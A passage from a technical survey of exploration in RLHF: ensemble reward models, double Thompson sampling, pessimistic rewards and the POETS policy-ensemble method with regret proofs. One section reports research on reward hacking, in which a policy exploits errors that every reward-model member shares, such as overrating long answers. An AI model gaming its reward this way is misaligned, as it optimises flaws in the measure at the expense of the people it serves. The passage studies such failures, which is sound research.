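To check that the variance caused the improvement, the researchers gave several references the same mean. Following that mean alone succeeded about 80% of the time. Training with the Gaussian process variance raised success to nearly 100%, but with variances from neural networks, including ensembles and dropout, success never exceeded about 20%. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not fix the problem. Training with an overconfident reference thus made the robot perform worse than if it had simply followed the mean, and using an ensemble did not correct the overconfidence.

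The uncertainty here is about what the expert would do. It does not shrink when the robot collects rewards, so trying a movement 1,000 times leaves its penalty unchanged. A language model's reference policy is similarly ambiguous. It may give an answer a low probability because the answer is bad or because the training text hardly covered the subject, and the KL penalty is the same in both cases.

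The proof that the regularised optimum does not depend on the amount of evidence assumes fixed coefficients, a fixed reference and an objective that contains only the mean rewards. K-learning adds a bonus to those means, VBOS gives each answer a coefficient that depends on the data, and Rudner and colleagues let the reference depend on the demonstrations. All three keep an entropy-like term or a KL penalty, so the limitation comes from weights that do not depend on the data, not from entropy or KL divergence. The uncertainty estimate must still come from a separate model of the data, and the quality of that model limits how well the policy can explore.

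## Exploring with an uncertain reward model in training from human feedback

RLHF already fits a reward model to the data, separately from the policy. If the reward model also estimates its uncertainty, a developer can use that estimate to choose which answers people compare next, and the policy needs no uncertainty estimate of its own. Usually, the language model samples two answers at random and a rater picks the better one. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration.

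### Double Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla and colleagues kept their language model, Gemini Nano, fixed and trained only the reward model, which consisted of ten small networks that took Gemini Nano's last-layer features as input. A penalty kept each network near its own random starting weights, which preserved some disagreement among the networks. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro replaced human raters, choosing between answers with some randomness.

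Their best method, double Thompson sampling, picks each pair as follows:

1. The language model writes 100 candidate answers to a prompt.
2. The learner draws one of the ten networks at random and takes the candidate with the highest score under it.
3. It draws a network again and takes the top candidate under the new draw.
4. If both draws give the same answer, it repeats step 3. After 30 failed attempts, it picks the second answer at random.

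After every 32 comparisons, all ten networks train on the stored results. Suppose six networks rank answer A first, three rank B first and one ranks C first. About 71% of the comparisons are between A and B, 22% between A and C, and the rest between B and C. The other 97 candidates use no labels because no network ranks any of them first.

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared this with passive exploration and two other rules. Boltzmann exploration used a single network and favoured answers with high estimated rewards. Infomax chose the pair of answers for which the ensemble disagreed most about the rater's preference. To test each reward model, they used it to pick the best of 100 new answers and measured how often the simulated rater preferred that answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

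Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule that didn't use uncertainty estimates, but it remained well behind double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far short, perhaps because it uses labels on any disagreement, even about two answers that are both clearly poor.

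The researchers also tracked the learners' estimates for one pair of answers. The simulated rater preferred the first answer 57.5% of the time. The learner with double Thompson sampling sometimes predicted the wrong preference, but its uncertainty interval always included the right one, and its prediction was eventually correct. The Boltzmann learner's prediction was still wrong after 40,000 comparisons.

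### Training the policy at the same time

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the language model as well. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the rater. Each round of their online loop has four steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
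2. For each prompt, the learner picks one of the 120 possible pairs, and the simulated rater chooses between the two answers.
3. The reward model takes a training step on the 64 choices.
4. The policy takes a training step based on the new reward estimates, using these prompts and 64 others for which it needs no labels.

The reward model is an epistemic neural network, with one main head and an ensemble of 100 members that have random prior functions and share features. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. The learner picks the pair of answers $Y, Y'$ for which the members' predictions vary most:

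$$\arg\max_{Y, Y'} \mathrm{Var}_k \bigl[\, p_k(Y \succ Y') \,\bigr],$$

where $p_k(Y \succ Y')$ is member $k$'s probability that the rater prefers $Y$. The variance is 0.16 if half the members put this probability at 0.9 and half at 0.1, but zero if they all put it at 0.5, so the rule does not spend labels on pairs that the members agree are a toss-up.

For a prompt asking whether a text about water intake was positive or negative, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

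This rule is essentially infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in the earlier experiments. Asghari and colleagues report no comparison between the two. Infomax may do better here because the candidates come from a policy that keeps improving, so fewer pairs consist of two poor answers.

Only the main head trains the policy. For an answer $Y$ paired with $Y'$, the update multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi(Y)$ by

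$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon.$$

The researchers call the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. Each pair enters the update in both orders, so with $p = 0.8$ and no nudge, the two answers get signals of 0.3 and −0.3. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the signals become 0.35 and −0.25. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights rather than a fixed reference.

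Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge.

Asghari and colleagues support the nudge with experiments but do not derive it. If the policy sampled from its full distribution, adding a constant to every signal would have no effect on average. But in these experiments it samples each token from the five most probable ones, so the constant tends to raise the total probability of those five. This may keep the policy from drifting towards text that is never sampled or scored. If so, the nudge works against an entropy bonus, which spreads probability more evenly across tokens.

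### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons from the initial policy, fits a reward model once and then trains the policy. Two intermediate versions help separate the causes of the reduction in comparisons.

| Version | Policy that writes the answers | Choice of pair |
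|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial policy | Random |
| Periodic | Policy retrained after every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Random |
| Full method | Current policy | Largest variance across the ensemble |

Online training with random pairs did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by uncertainty improved it further. The online version and the full method also differ in the shape of the reward model's head, but the larger head did not help the other versions, so the gap between the two measures the effect of choosing pairs by uncertainty fairly well. Asghari and colleagues plot all four curves but report the reduction in labels only for the full method, so the tenfold gain cannot be divided exactly between online training and the choice of pairs. In the 2024 experiments the language model was fixed, so the entire reduction in labels came from the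 choice of pairs.

By extrapolating, the researchers also project a 1,000-fold gain, with one million online comparisons matching a billion offline. They fitted the curve $1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to each policy's win rate against the initial model after $n$ labels. The training set allows only 200,000 comparisons, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

The measured result and the projection together imply that the equivalent number of offline labels grows roughly as the number of online labels raised to the power 2.2. If the true exponent were 1.5, the gain at one million labels would be about 70-fold.

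The same simulator supplied the labels and evaluated the results, so the experiment shows how quickly a policy can learn that simulator's preferences. Human raters may be less consistent.

### When random pairs do as well or better

Comparisons that help a learner find the best answer may be poor training data for another model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models write candidate answers and used an ensemble reward model to choose which pairs a language model would judge. They then trained a new reward model on the judged pairs, and separately trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

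| Choice of pair | Policy trained with DPO | New reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |

Double Thompson sampling often paired two strong answers, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. The reverse version pairs the best answer under one draw of the reward model with the worst under another. Both use the same uncertainty estimates, so the difference comes from the kind of pair. Asghari and colleagues in effect separate gathering information from training the policy. Their method sends the rater the most informative pair, but also trains the policy on the answers with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.

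*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each cycle with active selection took about 20 times as long as one with random pairs. The selection rule first picks the prompts on which the policy has the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Neither quantity measures epistemic uncertainty, so the result is better evidence about entropy as a guide to labelling than about ensembles.

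### What theory guarantees

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove a regret bound for a related algorithm. In each round, the learner draws a value function (which predicts future reward) from the posterior and follows the policy that is best under it. A rater then compares the outcome with one from the previous round's policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

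$$\kappa H \sqrt{d\, T \log \mathcal{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the class of value functions, and $d$ is a multi-step version of the eluder dimension. The constant κ reflects how little a rater's choice reveals about the difference in reward.

The proof relies on the fact that, given the data, a function drawn from the exact posterior has the same distribution as the true one. On average, the learner therefore predicts as much reward from its chosen policy as the optimal policy would deliver, so its regret is the average amount by which it overestimates the chosen policy's reward. Each round provides data about that policy, which reduces the error.

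The constant κ can be large. Feng and Fu set it to 2 for the usual preference model, but by their definition it must be at least the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve. At a reward difference of 10, that slope is about 0.000045, so κ must be at least 22,000.

The theorem also assumes that the class of value functions contains every average the posterior can produce. Feng and Fu note that adding these averages to a finite class can make the bound grow linearly in $T$. The theorem does not cover approximate posteriors, so it gives no guarantee for the ensembles in the experiments.

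*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) identifies a different reason why optimistic methods can fail, which affects three recent algorithms. All three fit a reward function to the comparisons while favouring functions under which the achievable reward is high relative to that of some baseline policy. One of them, VPO, samples both answers in each comparison from the current policy.

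Suppose one answer has a reward of 1, two others have a reward of 0, and the baseline usually gives the good answer. If the first comparison involves only the bad answers, VPO optimistically rates them above the untested good one. It then keeps comparing the bad answers, which gives no information about the good one. With probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least 0.5 per round for $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward it allows for. For $r_{\max} = 1$, that is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 240 million at β = 0.05.

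Exact double Thompson sampling would avoid this trap. If the prior treats all three answers alike, then learning that two of them are equally good leaves a 50% chance that the untested one is better than both, so about half the draws would rank it first.

The other two algorithms, XPO and SELM, in effect compare an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy. If the reference policy almost always gives a terrible answer, the current policy's answer nearly always wins, so the comparisons do not show which of two good answers is better.

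Li and Yan instead compare answers from the current and previous policies, as Feng and Fu do. When the reference policy is reasonably consistent with human preferences, their regret is of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with no factor exponential in $r_{\max}/\beta$. The exponent of $T$ is 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1, compared with 0.5 in earlier bounds that have the exponential factor. Their analysis covers a bandit with a finite set of answers and no prompts.

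### Using the same uncertainty for caution

Exploration includes answers whose rewards are uncertain because new labels can correct the reward model's mistakes. When a policy is trained against a finished reward model, there are no new labels. If the reward model overrates an answer, training makes that answer more likely, and the error remains. It then makes sense to lower the reward for answers on which the ensemble disagrees.

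Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both uses from one formula. If the belief about an answer's reward is normal with mean μ and standard deviation $s$, the policy should train on

$$\mu \pm \frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

The plus sign gives the bonus from K-learning, with β as the temperature. The minus sign gives the solution to a worst-case problem in which an adversary can shift the belief towards lower rewards, with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original belief. The table shows both versions for the earlier two-answer example at β = 0.1.

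| Reward used in training | B's probability after 2 trials | B's probability after 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 82% | 27% |
| Mean | 27% | 27% |
| Pessimistic | 3% | 27% |

Two common ways of combining an ensemble's rewards, taking the mean and taking the minimum, are special cases of the pessimistic version. The pessimistic reward approaches the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is near zero. If eight of ten members give an answer a reward of 1 and two give it 0, the mean is 0.8 and the minimum is 0. At β = 0.1, the exact pessimistic reward is 0.16.

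The normal approximation gives −0.09, which is lower than any ensemble member's prediction. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, although with five members the estimated variance is typically off by 71%.

Optimism is appropriate for choosing answers that a rater will soon score. Pessimism is appropriate when the policy will train for a long time against a reward model that gets no new labels, especially if the KL penalty is weak. If the penalty is strong, the mean reward estimate is usually enough. A drawback of pessimism is that the policy avoids poorly tested answers even when they are better.

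One training run can use optimism to choose the comparisons and pessimism to shape the policy's reward. Pessimism does not require a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest implicit reward across an ensemble of policies.

### How good the uncertainty estimates are

Both uses depend on whether disagreement reflects a real lack of knowledge. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four kinds of reward model: an ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of adapters that modify all the language model's layers, dropout, and a single linear head with an approximate posterior. The test gives higher scores to models that are confident when they correctly predict which of two answers people prefer, and uncertain when they predict wrongly.

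The linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training sets. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Methods with frozen features did much better when they started from a model already trained to predict preferences than when they started from a general language model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They tested only the estimates, so the ranking may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

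*RewardUQ* also points out that two ensemble members can agree on every comparison and still give the same answer very different scores, because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant. A term in the training loss that centres the rewards around zero reduces this false disagreement. The problem matters most for pessimism, which uses the variance of each answer's score. Asghari and colleagues avoid it when they choose pairs, because the constant cancels in a preference probability.

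Errors that all members share are harder to deal with. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each member's error as a shared part $c$ plus an individual part $u$. For $J$ members with independent individual parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

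The shared part of the error does not appear in the disagreement between members. If both parts have a variance of 1, going from 10 to 100 members lowers the variance of the mean's error only from 1.10 to 1.01. If every member overrates long answers, for example, the members can agree on a reward that is too high. Without disagreement, an optimistic learner does not seek out those answers to test them, and a pessimistic one does not lower their reward.

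Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all members of an ensemble cannot be detected from their scores alone, because the scores would be the same if the answers really were that good. Detecting such an error requires an outside measure of quality, such as an exact check, or further assumptions about the errors. They also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and using that uncertainty to choose comparisons worked no better than choosing them at random.

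## POETS: Thompson sampling with an ensemble of policies

Menet and colleagues introduced POETS (Policy Ensembles for Thompson Sampling) in May 2026. It trains several policies on differently weighted data. Each policy implies a reward function, so the differences between the policies can serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. POETS has no separate reward model, whereas ToSFiT and the RLHF methods keep the learner's belief about rewards in a separate model and then train a policy to act on it.

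### Reading a reward function from a policy

With its constant written out, a policy's implicit reward is

$$r_\pi(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has tripled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. Apart from the constant, their implicit rewards under this policy are 0.11 and −0.07, so the first answer's reward is 0.18 higher.

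Any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, whether or not its training went well. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that this does not mean the policy maximises any verifier's score. For example, the reference policy is optimal for a reward that is the same for every answer. The implicit rewards become informative only when training fits them to observed scores.

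POETS does this by regression. The constant $Z$ is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute for a language model, so the method compares each answer with the average of its group. For answers $a_1, \dots, a_G$ with average score $\bar r$ and average implicit reward $\bar r_\pi$, the loss for answer $a_j$ is

$$L_j = \Bigl[ \bigl(r(a_j) - \bar r\bigr) - \bigl(r_\pi(a_j) - \bar r_\pi\bigr) \Bigr]^2.$$

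The term $\beta \log Z$ is part of both $r_\pi(a_j)$ and $\bar r_\pi$, so it cancels. What remains is the adjusted reward from the discussion of policy collapse, $u(a) = r(a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$, and the loss becomes

$$L_j = \bigl( u(a_j) - \bar u \bigr)^2.$$

The loss for the group is zero when all the adjusted rewards in the group are equal, as they are at the regularised optimum.

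An entropy bonus fits into the same scheme because it is equivalent to using a larger KL coefficient and a flatter reference. Menet and colleagues use this bonus only in their search for quantum circuits, with an entropy coefficient of α = 0.02 and a KL coefficient of β = 0.001. This is equivalent to a KL coefficient of 0.021 towards a reference whose probabilities are raised to the power 1/21.

### GRPO as an ensemble with one member

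Only the policy's log probabilities in the loss depend on the network's weights $\theta$. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_j = -2\beta \bigl( u(a_j) - \bar u \bigr) \Bigl( \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_j) - \tfrac{1}{G} \textstyle\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_k) \Bigr).$$

The deviations $u(a_j) - \bar u$ add up to zero over the group, so the second term in the large brackets drops out of the average:

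$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_j \nabla_\theta L_j = -2\beta\, \frac{1}{G} \sum_j \bigl( u(a_j) - \bar u \bigr) \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_j).$$

Reducing this loss makes answers with above-average adjusted rewards more probable and the others less probable. The update is the same as GRPO's with $u(a_j) - \bar u$ as the advantage, except for a factor of 2β, which only rescales the step.

The match requires a version of GRPO that includes the KL penalty in each answer's reward and in the group average, whereas *DeepSeekMath* put it directly in the loss. The derivation also leaves out clipping and division by the standard deviation. In practice, Menet and colleagues start from GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of single tokens, and add the KL terms to its baseline.

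GRPO therefore amounts to a least-squares fit of one implicit reward function. In POETS terms, it is an ensemble of one member, with every answer weighted 1. A single fit gives an estimate for each answer but no spread around it.

The regression view also explains how one member can learn from another's answers. A policy gradient uses a policy's own samples to estimate how to improve that policy. With exact scores, the squared loss has the same minimum whichever policy generated the answers, as long as they cover enough of the possibilities. In an ensemble of 16, each member generates one answer in 16 on average, so it learns mostly from the other members' answers. A member can also train on answers from earlier rounds for the same reason.

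### One round of training

For a single prompt, each round has four steps:

1. For each answer in the group, the program picks one ensemble member at random, and that member writes the whole answer.
2. The scorer rates the answers.
3. Each member draws its own weight for each answer from a Poisson distribution with mean 1.
4. All members take a gradient step on their weighted losses, using the new batch and, if there is a replay buffer, stored batches from recent rounds.

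With 16 members, on average about six leave out a given answer, six count it once, and four count it two or more times. When training on mathematics, the program processes four questions at a time, with eight answers to each.

Some experiments keep the last 4 or 16 batches in a replay buffer, while others use only the newest batch. Replay lets the members learn more from each score, which is useful when an evaluation takes a lot of resources, but it takes more computing time and increases the risk of overfitting to early answers. An ensemble can reduce this risk if its members overfit in different ways, because new answers then come from policies with different preferences.

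### Four answers and two members

A small example shows how the weights create disagreement. Suppose a prompt has four common answers, A, B, C and D, which are equally likely under the reference policy, and the first group contains each once. An exact checker scores A and B as 1 and C and D as 0. Both members start as copies of the reference policy, so the adjusted rewards equal the scores. The rewards' deviations from the average are therefore 0.5 for A and B and −0.5 for C and D.

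Member 1 draws the weights 2, 0, 1 and 1, and member 2 draws 0, 2, 1 and 1. If each answer has its own logit and the learning rate is set so that a logit changes by the deviation times the weight, member 1's logits change by 1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, and member 2's by 0, 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The table includes a GRPO policy that takes the same step with all weights equal to 1.

| Answer | Score | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average of the members | GRPO |
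|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 55% | 20% | 38% | 37% |
| B | 1 | 20% | 55% | 38% | 37% |
| C | 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| D | 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 13% |

On average, the ensemble chooses almost exactly as GRPO does, but each member favours a different answer. In a neural network, raising the probability of A also makes similar answers more likely, so member 1 will tend to sample variations of A and member 2 variations of B.

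A weakness in the same example is that the members still disagree about A and B after one score each, when there is nothing left to learn about them because the checker is exact. They disagree only because a single training step has not fitted the scores. If they kept training on these four scores, their losses could all reach zero and the disagreement would vanish.

Now suppose there is a fifth answer, E, which is very rare under the reference policy and has never been sampled. Its logit does not change in either member, so both assign it an implicit reward equal to the group's average. With a separate logit for each answer, the ensemble would therefore disagree only about tested answers, although exploration requires disagreement about untested ones. POETS relies on the network to generalise, so that disagreement about tested answers carries over to similar untested ones.

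### One trunk with sixteen branches

Sixteen copies of a model with 8 billion parameters would take far too much memory. POETS instead uses one shared network, the trunk, and gives each member its own small correction to the output layer, the matrix that turns the network's final features into a logit for every token. If $h$ is the vector of features and $W$ the shared output matrix, member $i$ computes the logits

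$$W h + B_i A_i h.$$

This is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a large matrix through the product of two thin ones. In most experiments the rank is 128, so $A_i$ reduces the features to 128 numbers and $B_i$ expands these into a correction for every token. Qwen3-8B, used in several experiments, has 4,096 final features and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Each branch therefore has about 20 million weights, and sixteen branches have 320 million. Sixteen full output layers would have about 10 billion weights, more than the whole original model.

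During training, each batch passes through the trunk once, and then through all the branches in parallel. The backward pass sums the gradients from the branches before they reach the trunk, so it also goes through the trunk only once. During generation, each answer uses only one member's branch, so generating a batch takes the same time regardless of the number of members. Menet and colleagues measured the resources needed to train Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with a replay buffer of four batches.

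| Members | Peak memory | Generating answers, per round | Training, per round | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116.0 GB | 81.4 s | 36.6 s | 118.0 s |
| 8 | 124.9 GB | 81.1 s | 41.1 s | 122.2 s |
| 16 | 135.5 GB | 81.0 s | 46.1 s | 127.1 s |

Sixteen members add 7.7% to the total time and 16.8% to the memory. The training step takes 26% longer, but it accounts for about a third of each round. The relative overhead would be larger for a task with short answers or a longer replay buffer, because generation would take up less of the time.

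The branches' learning rate is 50 times the trunk's in the mathematics experiments, and the trunk does not train at all in the molecule search. A trunk that adapted quickly could fit the scores for all members at once, leaving little disagreement among the branches. Osband and colleagues had a related problem with their shared network. The gradients from its heads added up, which in effect raised the network's learning rate and made it converge too early in some games. Dividing these gradients by the number of heads gave the best final scores but slowed early learning.

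### Thompson sampling with a KL penalty

POETS approximates an exact procedure, KL-regularised Thompson sampling. In each round, the learner draws a reward function $\tilde r_t$ from its posterior, as in ordinary Thompson sampling. It then computes the regularised optimum for that function,

$$\pi_t(a) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a) \exp\!\left( \frac{\tilde r_t(a)}{\beta} \right),$$

and samples its answer from this policy, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling would take the top answer. Each member of POETS plays the part of one such $\pi_t$.

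The next table gives the probability of choosing B in the earlier example, where a noisy grader accepted A in 600 of 1,000 trials and accepted B in half of B's trials.

| β | One regularised policy, after 2 or 1,000 trials of B | KL-regularised Thompson sampling, after 2 trials | KL-regularised Thompson sampling, after 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 35% | 0.05% |
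| 0.001 | practically 0 | 35% | 0.0003% |

At β = 0.1, the random draw makes a modest difference, because the single policy already tries B often. As β falls, the single policy stops trying B even when there is little evidence, while Thompson sampling still tries it about a third of the time after two trials. At β = 0.001, the regularised version gives almost the same probabilities as ordinary Thompson sampling.

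Both methods in the table use the same KL penalty and coefficient, so the table compares one regularised policy with a random choice among many. Because of this penalty, Thompson sampling at β = 0.1 settles on choosing B 27% of the time, the regularised optimum for the true rewards, rather than always choosing A.

POETS also needs the penalty for its regression, because the coefficient β converts log probabilities into rewards. If β were zero, every policy's implicit reward would be zero for every answer.

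### A regret bound for exact posterior draws

Menet and colleagues prove a bound on the regularised regret of the exact procedure. They assume a Gaussian prior over the rewards, with a standard deviation of at most 1 for each answer, and Gaussian noise in the scores. The proof adapts an argument from *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013).

Let $r$ be the true reward function and $\pi^*$ its regularised optimum. Given the data so far, the unknown $r$ and the draw $\tilde r_t$ have the same distribution, because the posterior describes the first and generates the second. The learner obtains $\pi_t$ from $\tilde r_t$ by the same formula that leads from $r$ to $\pi^*$. The expected objective values are therefore equal as well:

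$$\mathbb{E}[J(\pi^*; r)] = \mathbb{E}[J(\pi_t; \tilde r_t)].$$

Substituting this into the expected regret of round $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\pi^*; r) - J(\pi_t; r)] = \mathbb{E}[J(\pi_t; \tilde r_t) - J(\pi_t; r)] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[ \sum_a \pi_t(a) \bigl( \tilde r_t(a) - r(a) \bigr) \Bigr].$$

In the original difference, the two KL penalties are for different policies, so they are generally unequal. After the substitution, both objectives contain the penalty for $\pi_t$, which does not depend on the reward function, so the penalties cancel. An entropy bonus would cancel for the same reason. The learner's expected loss is then the expected amount by which the sampled reward exceeds the true reward on the answers it chooses.

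The policy tends to choose answers that the draw overrates, and with more answers the largest overestimate is likely to be bigger. For a set of $|\mathcal{A}|$ answers, the proof allows for this with the factor

$$\zeta = 1 + \sqrt{2 \log(2|\mathcal{A}|) + 2}.$$

The expected loss in a round is at most ζ times the typical posterior standard deviation of the chosen answer. The factor ζ grows slowly with the number of possible answers, from 4.5 for 100 answers to 49 for the $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens.

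The last step limits how long the learner can keep choosing uncertain answers. A score for an answer with posterior variance $\sigma_t^2$ provides information of at least $\sigma_t^2 / C_\eta$, where $C_\eta = 2/\log(1+\eta^{-2})$ and η is the standard deviation of the noise. The total information from $T$ scores cannot exceed $\gamma_T$, the maximum that also appears in ToSFiT's regret bound. The variances of the chosen answers therefore add up to at most $C_\eta \gamma_T$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on the sum of the standard deviations, which gives

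$$\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(T) \le \zeta \sqrt{C_\eta\, T\, \gamma_T}$$

for the expected regret.

If the reward is linear in $d$ features, $\gamma_T$ is of order $d \log T$ and the average regret per round falls towards zero. With 10 features, a noise level of 0.5 and 100 answers, the bound on this average drops below one prior standard deviation after about 730 rounds. With $10^{500}$ answers it takes about 170,000 rounds, far more than the 4,000 to 8,000 evaluations in the searches with POETS, so the theorem's rate is more informative than its numerical value.

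The bound does not contain β, so it remains valid as the penalty becomes weaker. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, analyse the same exact algorithm and add a second bound that is better for strong penalties. With β again as the KL coefficient, their regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

$$\min\left\{ \sqrt{D\,T},\; \frac{D}{\beta} \right\},$$

where $D$ measures the complexity of the class of reward functions and is about $K$ for $K$ separate answers. The second bound grows only logarithmically with $T$, through the factors left out here. It is the smaller one when β exceeds $\sqrt{D/T}$, which agrees with the threshold that Ji and colleagues found for separate arms.

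Most experiments with POETS use β = 0.0001 or 0.001, and their runs are short enough that the $\sqrt{DT}$ bound is the smaller one. The molecule search uses β = 0.1 for 8,000 evaluations, so the second bound is smaller if $D$ is below 80.

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh also give a bound for a learner that samples from the regularised optimum for a single estimate, as long as the estimate stays within the range that the data support. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is of order $(D/\beta)\,e^{1/\beta}$. With 100 separate answers, 10,000 rounds and β = 0.1, the bound is about 1,000 for Thompson sampling and about 22 million for the single estimate, which is more than any learner could lose in 10,000 rounds. The penalty and its coefficient are the same in both cases, so the exponential factor comes from relying on one estimate. These are upper limits, and a learner with a single estimate can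 do much better than its bound.

### From the theorem to POETS

Menet and colleagues write that POETS "inherits" this bound, and they support the link with measurements of how well the ensemble's disagreement tracks its errors. However, the theorem covers only the exact procedure and so does not apply to POETS. The proof depends on $\tilde r_t$ having exactly the same distribution as the true reward function, but POETS replaces that draw with one of 16 partly trained policies. Li and colleagues proved that Ensemble++, an approximation with shared parts, can match Thompson sampling's regret in linear bandits, but nobody has proved a comparable result for POETS.

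POETS departs furthest from the theorem at the start of training. All the matrices $B_i$ begin at zero, so every member is initially an exact copy of the reference policy. The ensemble therefore has no spread before any data arrive, which is when an exact posterior is widest. The members separate only as training proceeds, partly because of the Poisson weights and partly because each $A_i$ has different random starting values.

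Osband and colleagues gave their heads different random starting weights and expected their method to work as long as the heads were at least as spread out as the correct posterior. POETS violates this condition in the first rounds.

Experiments with other ensembles suggest that the missing prior matters. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles whose members differed only in their random starting weights with ensembles that also had random prior functions, or both prior functions and bootstrapped data. In linear regression, the first kind showed no uncertainty because every member reached the same solution. The third kind matched the exact posterior with suitable settings and enough members. Prior functions greatly improved joint predictions for several inputs, and bootstrapping helped further when some inputs were much noisier than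 others. POETS uses bootstrapping without prior functions, a combination the comparison did not include.

The gap is most serious when rewards are rare, because a bootstrapped ensemble that has seen only zero rewards may predict zero everywhere (*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In POETS, if every answer in the first group fails, every deviation is zero regardless of the Poisson weights, so no member changes. On a hard prompt with no successes, the members can differ only through what they have learned from other prompts, and the ensemble otherwise explores exactly as the reference policy does.

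It is reasonable to accept this for a language model. In the earlier example with three answers, the reference policy gives the correct answer a probability of 1%. With independent normal priors of standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, exact Thompson sampling would choose this answer about a quarter of the time in the first round, which would help a lot.

The same prior would work very badly over all possible texts. In the earlier example with $10^{12}$ strings of nonsense, the largest random draw is about 7, which multiplies the probability of that string by $e^{70}$, so nearly every first answer would be nonsense. A useful prior must encode which texts are plausible, and starting every ensemble member from the pre-trained model is a simple way to keep that knowledge.

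The shared trunk also limits disagreement because the branches, like the heads in Osband and colleagues' work, can disagree only about differences that the shared features capture. Training the trunk moves all members together. The trunk receives the sum of their gradients, and the average of 16 Poisson weights has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so it learns from nearly unweighted data, much as a single GRPO policy would.

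A small β also makes the implicit rewards slow to match the scores. At β = 0.001, a policy represents a one-point difference between two answers only after training has changed their log odds by 1,000. Until then, its implicit rewards understate the difference. A partly trained member is still much closer to the reference than an exact posterior draw, which would already put nearly all its probability on the answer with the highest reward under that draw.

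The spread of the ensemble members therefore depends on the training settings as well as the data. A higher learning rate for the branches drives them apart faster, and on one task Menet and colleagues doubled this rate to get enough disagreement. The spread of an exact posterior depends only on the prior, the noise level and the data.

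## What the POETS experiments show

To test whether POETS explores better than a single regularised policy, Menet and colleagues compared the two on searches for proteins, molecules and quantum circuits, and on mathematics and coding problems. Unless stated otherwise, their results are averages over 25 random seeds.

### Varying α and β for both methods

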